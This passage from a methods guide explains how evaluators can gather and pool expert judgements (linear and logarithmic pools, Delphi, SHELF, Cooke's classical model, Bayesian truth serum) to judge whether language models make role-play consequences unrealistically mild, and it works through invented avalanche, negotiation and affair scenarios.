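The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. They are 28 to 72, or 0.39, for flawed questions and 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, for clear ones, so the odds are about two and a half times as high for flawed questions.

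Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, perhaps because the physicians could agree that the matter was uncertain. In an elicitation, that kind of uncertainty should appear within each expert's distribution, not as a conflict between experts.

The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. That figure describes how well a label predicts disagreement in a single case, and rewriting scenarios could have a larger effect on the total. Physicians disagreed in about 19% of the labelled cases. If they had disagreed no more often on the flawed questions than on the others, the rate would have been about 13%, so better wording might remove nearly a third of the disagreements. This assumes that the wording caused them, which nobody has shown, and questions with missing context may also be harder in other ways.

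Most of the rest is unexplained. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and 81.8% came from neither the physician nor the criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so finding the bad expert is unlikely to solve the problem. Some physicians may also have been inconsistent. No one judged the same case twice, but the paper cites a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

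The physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on a text, so the percentages won't apply to death rates. The percentages still suggest clarifying the scenario before pooling the experts' answers. The facilitator first asks each expert to list the facts they assumed, then compares the lists. If the experts pictured different routes back from the hut, the evaluator adds "the return takes another ten minutes" to the scenario. If they disagreed about the fingertip, the evaluator adds a rule for it. The experts then answer the new version, and the language model gets the same text.

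The evaluator shouldn't add facts just to get the experts to agree, though. Stating how deep the companion is buried would probably reduce their disagreement, but the depth was left unspecified on purpose.

### Experts who can't fully explain themselves

Asking experts for their criteria is of limited help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then added the expert's own account of how they assign scores. Adding the account made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points.

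Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit. The experts also wrote their explanations after scoring the proposals, so the explanations may be rationalizations. The result may also be due to the model, since the study used only one model and one editing method. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should pool the experts' scores and not try to reconstruct them from the explanations.

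The model matched the experts' scores on technical validity 36% of the time, but on innovativeness only 4% of the time. The paper attributes this to judgements of value and outside knowledge being harder to learn than judgements based on the proposal's text. However, market size, which the paper earlier lists among the subjective scores, had the second-highest match rate, at 34%.

The experts also changed their minds. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest an easy check, which is to ask the same expert again later. If the invented rescue doctor says 55 deaths in May and 70 in August, a gap of 15 deaths between the doctor and someone else isn't much of a disagreement.

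### One unsure expert or two sure camps

In an invented panel of ten experts, five say that 90% of companions die and five say 10%, and each is sure of their figure to within a few points. The average is 50%, but all ten would be astonished if that were the true rate. An eleventh expert, who also says 50% but thinks anything from 10% to 90% is possible, would not be surprised.

Suppose one camp of experts puts a companion's chance of dying at about 10% and the other puts it at about 90%. Someone who trusts both camps equally could reasonably estimate 50% for one companion, but that is a bad standard for a hundred playthroughs. If either camp is right, the companion should die in about 10 of them or about 90, so a model that produces 50 deaths is wrong in both cases.

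Reporting an average without the disagreement behind it also makes the standard look too certain. Suppose the patroller, the guide and the doctor, all invented, each have knowledge worth 20 cases. The standard deviations of their death rates are then about 7, 9 and 11 percentage points. If the evaluator trusts them equally, the combined variance is

average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central figures

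The total variance is 79 + 217 = 296 squared percentage points, which gives a standard deviation of 17 points. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the disagreement. An evaluator who treated the average death rate of 75% as one expert's answer worth 20 cases would report a standard deviation of about 9 points.

Statistical methods can't always find a sensible middle. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) use a simulated panel of ten engineers who judge whether a pump will fail in a flood. Eight give probabilities between 33% and 49%, and two give 9% and 11%. The plain average is 35%. The paper's own method groups experts who reason alike, so that the larger group doesn't dominate just because it has more members. It produces an estimate of 30%, which no one on the panel gave.

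A pooled distribution can be better than any individual expert's, even if no expert believes it. Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed a real study in which 11 experts on dams answered questions with known answers. All of them gave ranges that were too narrow. The equally weighted average of their distributions scored better than every individual expert, because averaging narrow ranges that conflict produces a wide one. This is a reason to publish the whole pooled distribution, including both humps if it has two, rather than only its middle value.

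### Averaging and multiplying

*Pooling* means combining several experts' distributions into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the *linear pool*, a weighted average for each outcome:

pooled share = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + *w*₃ × *p*₃

Here *p*₁ is the first expert's share for that outcome, *w*₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The 2019 review *Aggregating predictions from experts* associates equal weights with the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. With equal weights, the invented avalanche panel's share for D is (90 + 80 + 55) / 3 = 75.

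The *logarithmic pool* multiplies where the linear pool adds:

pooled share = *k* × *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × *p*₃^*w*₃

The constant *k* makes the shares add up to 100%. With three equal weights, the evaluator multiplies the three figures for each outcome, takes the cube root and rescales. For B, 5 × 10 × 15 is 750, with a cube root of 9.1, and C is the same. For D, 90 × 80 × 55 is 396,000, with a cube root of 73.4. For A, the product is 0 × 0 × 15 = 0. The total is 91.6, and dividing by it gives these results:

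| Pool of the three invented experts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| Logarithmic (rounded) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

In the logarithmic pool, if one expert gives an outcome zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero. The doctor expects 15 unharmed companions out of 100, but the pool gives that outcome no chance at all, not even one in a million. The patroller and the guide may only have meant that such luck is rare. If they had each said 1 in 1,000, the pooled share for A would be 0.6%, and if they had said 1 in 100, it would be 2.6%. The facilitator therefore needs to check for empty outcomes before using this rule.

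*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a study of the American steel supply, describes the linear pool as more conservative because it doesn't rule out anything an expert considers plausible. In a test for softening, this means that a model that is too mild can pass if the doctor is wrong, since the 5% of companions who end up unharmed come entirely from the doctor's estimate. The linear pool is probably still the better default, because one expert's careless zero can't erase an outcome another has seen. Neither pool helps with the panel split between 90% and 10%, because both give exactly 50%.

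### Letting the experts reconsider

A formula can't tell the doctor something the patroller knows. In the *Delphi* method, experts exchange reasons without meeting. Wilson and colleagues describe a version for probabilities, which would work like this for the avalanche:

1. Each expert fills in the figures for A to D privately, usually online, and writes down the reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone the figures and reasons without names.
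3. Each expert revises the figures or leaves them alone, again with reasons.
4. The exchange stops after a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three, or when nobody changes anything.
5. The facilitator combines the last set of answers, normally in a linear pool with equal weights.

Anonymity lets a young patroller contradict a famous doctor. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of a childbirth injury, objects that committees and the Delphi method try to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. The objection applies more to committees than to this version of Delphi, which can end with the experts still disagreeing widely. But experts may still move towards the majority just to finish the process.

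In SHELF, the experts answer privately before meeting to see one another's distributions and argue about the evidence. The facilitator then asks what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. The patroller can still believe the figure of 90, but has to say how much weight a neutral person would give the doctor's case.

In Williams and colleagues' trial, the specialists did more than average their individual estimates when they met. For two of the five quantities, they looked at published data and settled on lower values than they had given individually. The distributions they agreed on were also narrower than those calculated by pooling their private answers. This could mean that they were better informed or that they were overconfident, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. Other known risks of meetings include loud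 or senior experts dominating and members concealing their real views. Dong and colleagues add that people who know something the rest of the group doesn't are often bad at explaining it.

In the *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. A formula pools the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. This seems a good choice for an avalanche panel because the discussion can uncover a misreading, and the second private answers still show who remains unconvinced.

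### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights treat a well-calibrated expert and a hopeless one alike. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead gives experts weights according to how well they answer *calibration questions*, whose answers the evaluator knows and the experts don't. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. This creates four parts: below the range, its lower half, its upper half, and above the range. They should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
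2. The evaluator counts how many true values fall in each part.
3. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1.
4. The *information score* rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise play safe with very wide ones.
5. The evaluator multiplies the two scores, sets the weight of anyone below a calibration cut-off to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The weights then go into a linear pool.

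For *N* questions, the calibration score starts from

*T* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*) over the four parts

where *s* is the share of true values that fell in a part and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. The information score uses a similar sum, of *p* × ln(*p* / *r*), averaged over the questions. Here *r* is the part's width as a share of all the values under consideration.

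Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. The first has 2, 8, 7 and 3 true values in the four parts, so 5 fall outside the ranges when only 2 should. *T* is about 4.0 and the calibration score is 0.27. The second has 5 in each part, so 10 fall outside. *T* is about 20.4 and the score is 0.00014. Before information scores are included, the first expert has about 1,900 times the second's weight. Narrower ranges won't make up the difference, because information scores vary far less. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which used the model for the World Health Organization, describes even a twofold difference in information scores as very noticeable. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, from the same project, notes that the calibration score predominates.

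A Dutch study used the model to answer a question very similar to the one in a test for softening. Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024), in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, gave surgeons written descriptions of 16 frail patients and asked how likely each patient was to die within 30 days of an operation. The 14 calibration questions came from the records of 7,506 real patients. For one of them, the surgeons had to estimate what percentage had died among patients over 90 who could walk without aids and had no dementia.

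Four trauma surgeons and five residents answered every question. Performance weighting gave two of the residents 93% of the weight. Across the 16 patients, the estimated death rates ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. The choice of weights made a large difference to the standard, and nobody could check which version was closer to the truth because the patients were fictional.

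An avalanche panel could base its calibration questions on figures in the Swiss records, such as the share of people who survived after organised rescuers dug them out. The facilitator would have to keep any figures used this way out of the dossier, at least until the experts had answered, so the experts couldn't learn from them beforehand.

### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

Dong and colleagues cite a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but it used Cooke's own measures and the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test would leave out one question when setting the weights, then check the pooled judgment on that question.

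Wilson and colleagues did this with 45 real studies. They were mainly interested in their own method. On average, it almost certainly did better than equal weights (99.9% probability), but only probably did better than Cooke's model (66%). This is indirect evidence that Cooke's weights have some value on new questions.

Williams and colleagues compared the methods directly on the ten questions with known answers, each time using the other nine to set Cooke's weights. Lower scores are better here:

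| | Error of the central estimate | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| Cooke's model | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 |

Cooke's model had the most accurate central estimates, and SHELF did best on the logarithmic score, which takes the whole distribution into account. But only three specialists took part. SHELF also had an advantage because the group was answering the questions for a second time, with a facilitator in the room to explain them.

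Critics most often object that too few experts influence the result. According to Wilson and colleagues, one expert often gets all the weight. If the invented patroller got all of it, the avalanche standard would be (0, 5, 5, 90), and the evaluator would have paid for a panel but used only one expert. With weights of 50% for the patroller, 40% for the guide and 10% for the doctor, the standard would be (1.5, 8, 8, 82.5).

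Such concentrated weights are a problem because a score based on ten questions is unreliable. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The specialist in their study who gave odd answers shows how a few questions can decide whose judgements receive weight.

The questions also tend to resemble one another. If most of them concern the same unusually deadly winter, good experts will be wrong about all of them together. Calleo (2026) simulates this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a single-author preprint. A test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In the simulations, choosing the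 cut-off to maximize the pool's score gave one or two experts most of the weight and gained little or nothing on new questions. Performance weights without that step still beat equal weights in the simulations.

Weighting experts without a cut-off doesn't guarantee a balanced panel. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, used this method so that all 27 teachers would count. One teacher still received about a fifth of the weight, and another received far less than 0.1%.

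For most role-play scenarios, weighting the experts equally after a discussion is probably good enough. Performance weights make sense when there are 20 or more calibration questions from varied sources, and even then the evaluator should also publish the equally weighted pool. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the language model's results, because the avalanche death rate can be anywhere from 55% to 90% depending on the choice.

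### When to publish a pool

Pooling the experts' estimates is convenient because it gives readers one standard. The pooled estimate is a fair summary when the experts have read the same scenario, have heard one another's reasons and still differ by no more than their own stated uncertainty. For example, if three experts estimate 70, 75 and 80 deaths, each give or take 10, the average leaves out very little.

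Reports should always show each expert's distribution next to the pooled one, which adds only one table. Readers can then see whether the verdict on a language model depends on the pooling. In the avalanche example, suppose 20 of 100 companions die in a model's scenarios. That is much milder than all three experts' distributions, so the verdict is the same whichever expert is used. If 65 die, the model is too mild by the patroller's and the guide's distributions but not by the doctor's, and a report that gave only the pooled figure of 75 would hide this. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about medical tests. If the full set of judgements is kept, readers can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

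When experts fall into two camps, the evaluator should publish a standard for each camp instead of pooling their estimates. The panel split between 90% and 10% needs more evidence, and averaging the estimates to 50% would hide that. For the avalanche, Swiss records already provide some evidence, and they point to a death rate between the guide's estimate and the doctor's. Other disagreements persist because there is no fact to find, so more records won't settle them.

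### What a larger panel buys

More experts make the average more accurate only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If every expert's typical error is *σ* and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*, the typical error of an average of *n* experts is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

Williams and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of studies had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. Suppose one expert is typically off by 15 percentage points, and 0.67 applies to every pair:

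| Number of experts | Typical error if mistakes are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 12.4 |

When experts make correlated mistakes, going from 3 experts to 30 improves the estimate by less than one percentage point. Thirty avalanche instructors who learned from the same textbook will together give an estimate little better than one instructor's. In Williams and colleagues' trial, the correlations between the errors of each pair of the three specialists were 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63. A negative correlation means that when one specialist guesses too high, the other tends to guess too low, so averaging their guesses cancels part of the error. An evaluator can't measure these correlations before hiring anyone, but a coroner and a hospital doctor probably make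 less similar mistakes than two hospital doctors.

A larger panel also makes it easier to tell how common each view is. In 94% of the HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a judgement, so a split was almost always a tie, and nobody could say which view was unusual. With three avalanche experts, the evaluator can't tell whether the doctor's view is rare or shared by half the profession, but ten would give a better idea. Five to ten people from at least three lines of work therefore seems a reasonable panel for a scenario with serious consequences. Beyond ten, the money would probably be better spent on looking for records.

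## Scenarios with no clear answer

Better records could settle what happens to a buried skier, because such burials have a death rate whether or not anyone knows it. Four other invented scenarios look harder:

- A job applicant bluffs about a rival offer, as in the negotiation scenario above.
- A husband tells his wife about a brief affair that ended a year ago.
- A tenant turns down a settlement and goes to court with an untested argument. She claims that her landlord, who disabled her electronic lock by phone, broke an old law against changing a tenant's locks.
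- A knight in a heroic fantasy takes a spear in the shoulder and rides on to the battle instead of resting.

An expert could reasonably answer "it depends" to all four. The evaluator then has to find out what the expert means, because the phrase can refer to at least five different problems.

### Five meanings of "it depends"

An expert who says a scenario has no clear answer may mean that nobody has counted the outcomes. Some share of applicants who bluff lose the job, but no one records how many. The IPCC (2007), the UN panel that assesses climate research, credits the economist Frank Knight with separating risk, where theory and reliable data give the probabilities, from uncertainty, where the data may be fragmentary or missing. The bluff falls under uncertainty, but the share of applicants who lose the job can still be estimated. The evaluator can have pairs of people act out the scene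 and count the results, or ask experts for a range. Acting it out costs money, and the experts' range may be too wide to be useful.

The scenario may also leave out a fact the therapist needs to predict the result, such as whether the wife already suspects the affair. If the husband would know this, the evaluator should add it to the scenario. If he wouldn't, the evaluator can split the scenario into two versions and ask about each. Suppose a therapist expects 30 of 100 couples to separate within a year if the wife suspected and 60 if she didn't. A single figure for both versions would be an average weighted by how common each is, so it would be 45 if half the wives suspected. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of versions, so five facts would require 32.

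The result often depends on how another person responds, here the manager, the wife or the judge. Experts predict such responses poorly, as Green and Armstrong's conflict forecasts showed, and the language model writes the response itself. It helps to describe the person, for example as a manager with a fixed salary budget and a second candidate who is nearly as good. But if the description adds that the manager rejects anyone who makes an ultimatum, it gives away the answer, and the scenario only tests whether the model read it.

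People can also agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is harmful. One therapist may consider a separation the worst result of the confession, while another may consider it better than a marriage that rests on a lie. Consulting more experts won't resolve this. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when people disagree about whether a text is sarcastic, positive or offensive, the cause is often a real difference between readers, not careless labelling. In the paper's three datasets, the more popular of two labels got 75 to 83% of the votes on average.

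Evaluators can't measure softening without an agreed order of severity. They can state the value judgement openly ("in this item, separation counts as worse than staying together") and publish how many of the experts agree, so that readers who disagree can ignore the item. Or they can compare only the share of couples who separate, which can show that a model's stories are unrealistic, but not that they are too mild.

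Finally, a fictional world may have its own rules. A trauma surgeon knows what a spear does to a shoulder, and a fantasy editor knows what usually happens to heroes in novels, but neither can know what happens to a wounded knight in that world unless someone writes the rules down. If wounds kill as they do in real life, the surgeon is the right expert. If a wounded fighter who doesn't rest rolls a ten-sided die each night and dies on a 1 or 2, the evaluator needs no expert to calculate that the chance of dying within three nights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. However, such an item tests whether the model follows a stated rule, and a model that does so might still understate the effects of a realistic wound.

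### Sorting the four scenarios

| Scenario | What makes it unclear | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff about a rival offer | Nobody has counted; the manager decides | Describe the manager's position and ask for a range |
| Confession of an affair | Missing facts; the wife decides; disputed harm | Split by whether she suspects, then state which result counts as worse |
| Untested legal argument | The judge decides; no past cases | Name the state and the court, then ask for a range |
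| Wound in a heroic fantasy | The world's rules are unknown; so is the depth of the wound | Write the rules down, or drop the item |

All four have more than one problem, so it makes sense to start with the problems that better writing can solve. For example, asking the therapist for numbers is pointless until the evaluator has decided whether the wife suspects.

The legal argument fits the division worst. Once an appeal court has ruled on the electronic lock, lower courts follow the ruling, so 100 tenants will never bring the same untested argument. The evaluator could ask instead, "If 100 judges of this court each heard the argument separately, how many would accept it?" A lawyer can answer from experience of how readily local judges apply old housing laws to new technology. Because nobody will ever observe those 100 judges, the evaluator should label the answer as an opinion.

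### Asking for less than a distribution

An expert who can't give a full probability distribution may still know something useful, such as the direction of a change, its size to within a factor of ten, or its upper and lower bounds. IPCC guidance lets climate scientists with the same difficulty report any of these.

Bounds are the most useful of these for a test of softening. For the bluff, an invented hiring manager gives the fewest and the most applicants out of 100 who could plausibly end up with each result. The two models are also invented:

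| Result after two weeks | Fewest | Most | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 or more | 0 | 10 | 35 | 8 |
| A smaller raise | 10 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| The original $70,000 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| No job | 10 | 50 | 5 | 12 |

Statisticians call such bounds *imprecise probabilities*. They allow every distribution that stays within them and adds up to 100. Unlike a Dirichlet distribution, they don't treat any of these as more likely than the others. The facilitator should check that the lower bounds add up to no more than 100 and the upper bounds to at least 100, because otherwise no distribution fits.

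Bounds on single results also limit their combinations. At most 10 + 40 = 50 applicants can get a raise of any kind. Model 1 gives raises to 70, so it is too mild whichever of the allowed distributions is true. Model 2 passes, although it is near the mild end for the two kinds of raise and for lost jobs. One such result proves little, but the same pattern in most of 30 scenarios would be suspicious.

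If the expert will answer only one question, it should be about the worst result. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, encourage authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, in numbers where possible and otherwise in words, because unlikely results can have large effects. A test for softening also needs the extremes because a lenient model leaves out severe results. "At least 10 of 100 bluffers lose the job" is enough to detect the softening in Model 1.

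At a minimum, an evaluator can ask experts for an ordering, such as "worse than after the better choice". Experts who can't agree on a death rate for the avalanche would probably still agree that more companions die if the skier leaves than if the skier searches. The evaluator then runs both choices through the model and compares the results. For the ordering to hold, leaving must be worse at every cutoff on the outcome scale, with fewer companions unharmed, fewer without lasting injury, and fewer alive.

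This catches a model in which choices make no difference, but not one that is equally lenient about every choice. If 70 companions would really die after leaving and 25 after searching (invented figures), a model that produces 7 and 2 deaths gets the order right but leaves out about nine in ten of the deaths.

An ordering can also fail when the choice is a gamble. A bluff may win a $90,000 salary more often than an honest request but also lose the job more often, so ordering the outcomes doesn't settle which choice is worse. Whether the bluff is a poor choice then depends on how badly the applicant needs the work, which is again a value judgement. The evaluator can avoid that judgement by asking only whether bluffers lose the job more often.

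### Checking answers that no outcome will confirm

Experts normally have some reason to be careful if they know that somebody will check their figures against the facts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers when no such check is possible. He advises against using them if there is even a small chance of finding out the truth. For example, an evaluator could promise negotiators a bonus for accuracy on one of ten scenarios. After they answer, the evaluator would choose the scenario at random and have pairs of people act it out.

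No such option exists with the 100 judges. Paying experts for agreeing with one another, the obvious substitute, rewards them for hiding what only they know. In Lehmann's example, players label a photo of a lynx. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the others probably won't know the species.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, gets around this by asking each expert two questions:

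1. What is your answer?
2. What share of your colleagues will give each answer?

An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, write the score as

score = ln(*x* / *y*) + the sum of *x*ₖ × ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ) over all the answers

Here *x* is the share of people who gave the same answer as this expert, and *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, *x*ₖ is the actual share for answer *k* and *p*ₖ is the share this expert predicted. That part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

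Suppose 100 housing lawyers say whether most judges of the court would accept the tenant's argument. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the lawyers will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25.0% for yes and 73.6% for no.

| The lawyer's answer | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
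| Yes | ln(0.40 / 0.250) = 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| No | ln(0.60 / 0.736) = −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

The lawyers who said yes win although they were in the minority, because yes was more common than the group had expected.

Before the results are in, a lawyer who believes yes can expect to score better by answering honestly. She takes her own opinion as a sign that others share it, so she expects 35% to say yes. She also knows that most colleagues disagree with her and will predict less, and she can work out that the average prediction will be about 24%. She therefore expects yes to be more common than predicted and no to be less common, with 65% of the answers against a prediction of about 74%. She expects to lose points if she lies and says no, and the same reasoning leads a lawyer who believes no to say no.

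The reasoning assumes that the lawyers start from the same background beliefs, that those who reach the same answer draw the same conclusions about their colleagues, and that everyone else answers honestly. The original version also needs a large panel and a fixed list of answers. Lehmann mentions later versions that work with as few as two or three people, but these are usually more complex. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the score to training language models, lists two conditions from Prelec's paper under which people gain little by answering honestly. Either everyone already knows how common each answer is, or people give the same answer for different reasons, as lawyers often do.

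Even when everything works, the score rewards experts only for saying what they believe. It compares the lawyers' answers with each other, not with a judge's. If all 100 lawyers learned from a textbook that misreads the old law, each could report an honest belief, earn the points and be wrong. Similarly, the score might lead an avalanche instructor who exaggerates deaths on purpose to stop, but an instructor who believes the exaggeration would repeat it.

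The predictions can sometimes also help to find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) recommends choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In one of the paper's studies, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and thought that almost everyone would agree. Those who said it isn't expected to be in the minority, so "no", the correct answer, was more popular than predicted. Over 490 questions, this rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

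All 490 questions had answers the researchers could look up, so the rule's success may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Prelec and colleagues warn that the rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading. They suggest beginning such questions with "Given current evidence". The rule also picks one answer and gives no frequencies, so it suits orderings better than distributions.

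There is little evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest. Frank and colleagues paid online workers a cent for every coin toss they reported as heads. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails, but workers reported only 43%. The figure was 47% among workers who were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would get a bonus, though they never saw their scores. In a similar experiment with dice, also showing participants their scores did not make them significantly more honest. Being told that lies could be detected may explain the whole effect.

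Lehmann finds the same weakness in most other tests and doesn't yet recommend any of the schemes for practical use. He adds that it can be untrue to tell people they will earn the most by being honest, because groups can sometimes earn as much or more by coordinating on a false answer. In one experiment with a related scheme, participants soon began coordinating on false answers, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

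A simpler scheme rewards a group of experts if its median answer is close to that of a separate group. The scheme works with numbers, so it could handle answers "out of 100". Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 online participants in which the scheme produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people paid for real accuracy. But the participants were trying to match proven forecasters, and there is no list of proven forecasters for how marriages turn out after an affair.

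A flat fee and a request for reasons are probably enough for a panel of five to ten experts, but asking them to predict their colleagues' answers is still useful. A lawyer who answers "90 of 100 judges would accept it" and expects every colleague to agree may not know that the question is contested.

### When an expert scores like a coin toss

Contested scenarios also make models harder to compare. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers tests in which the reference answer is whatever most experts chose. If 60% of experts typically choose the majority answer to a question, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, and a random guess between two answers will match it 50% of the time. On 100 such questions, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If 90% of experts typically choose the majority answer, that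 chance is 99%.

When experts split evenly, an expert and a random labeller score alike, so their scores can't be used to distinguish skill from guessing. At 60% agreement, their scores differ by 10 points on average, which could be detected with thousands of questions. But with only 100 questions, chance alone typically moves each score by about 5 points.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference answers, and three others took the test alongside several AI models. One task was to say whether the image showed a medical device such as a tube:

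| Agreement among the five radiologists | Images | The other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Three against two | 50 | 67% | 62% |

Google's Gemini 3 was far behind on the clear images and almost level on the contested ones. An older Gemini model seemed better than its successor where the radiologists were split, and worse where they agreed. Some of the paper's other contrasts rest on very little data. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was nearly level with the radiologists overall but far behind on the unanimous images. The measure used depends on finding the positive cases, and only about six of the unanimous images showed an enlarged heart.

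According to the paper, the problem remains when a test compares models with the full spread of expert answers, but the proof covers only majority answers. The claim is partly right for softening. Random variation between patients isn't a problem for a test based on distributions, because such a test counts deaths rather than marking each one right or wrong.

Disagreement about the distribution is a problem because it widens the bounds, and a program that picks results at random can pass if the bounds are too wide. Such a program would produce each of the bluff's four results in about 25 of 100 playthroughs. It would fail the invented hiring manager's bounds only because at most 10 of the 100 applicants can get $90,000. If that limit had been 30, the program would have passed. Evaluators can run this check on every item before they test a real model, and an item that the random program would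 pass isn't worth including.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of items at each level. That also seems right for role-play. If a test averages results from 40 clear scenarios and 20 contested ones, the contested ones can obscure a lenient model's failures on the clear ones. Separate reporting requires several experts per scenario, because a single expert can't reveal disagreement.

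### Whether to leave contested scenarios out

The case for excluding scenarios with no clear answer is practical. They take up expensive expert time and often fail to separate good models from bad ones. Evaluators may also present their own opinions about marriage or loyalty as realism. A company whose model did badly on the confession scenario could fairly object that the score reflects the evaluator's dislike of divorce.

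People who use role-play for practice often want to rehearse situations with no clear answer, such as asking for a raise or admitting a mistake. A test made up of avalanches and heart attacks would leave these out. It would also miss the area with the strongest evidence that simulated consequences are too mild, since simulated patients and customers give in too easily and most situations with no clear answer depend on whether someone gives in.

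Contested scenarios can still reveal that a model is extremely lenient. Therapists may disagree about whether 20 or 70 of 100 wives would leave after the confession (invented figures), but hardly any would say that none would. If separation counts as the worse result, a model in which all 100 wives forgive their husbands by the end of the evening is too lenient by almost every therapist's standard.

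It therefore seems better to keep contested scenarios in a separate group, give them bounds or orderings instead of distributions, and leave them out of any ranking of models. The evaluator should drop any scenario whose test random endings would pass, and any set in a world without stated rules, though the knight scenario can stay if someone writes down what a spear does in its world.

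## Rubrics for scoring a single playthrough

Someone has to read the model's stories, whether the experts have given a full distribution, bounds or only an ordering. In an invented playthrough of the avalanche scenario, the patrol digs the companion out after 35 minutes, and the companion sits up, shivering a little but unharmed, which is result A. The three invented experts' pooled distribution puts A at 5 cases in 100, so a realistic model should write such an ending about once in 20 playthroughs. An evaluator who treats it as an error is penalizing the model for an outcome that the experts consider unlikely but possible.

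A grader can see other faults in a single story, however common its ending is in real life. The story may contradict the scenario, for example if the patrol arrives after three minutes although the hut is ten minutes away. It may describe something impossible, such as a companion who is found without a heartbeat after 40 minutes and is back at work a week later. (Strapazzon and colleagues know of no such recovery.) Or it may leave the ending unexplained. The companion who asks about the ski could have survived because of an air pocket or a shallow burial, but if the story mentions neither, a trainee won't learn that the survival was luck.

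A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, each worth points, that a person or another language model uses to score a playthrough. The simplest rubric would give each ending points according to how many experts expect it. Medical schools have scored students in much this way since the late 1990s.

### The script concordance test

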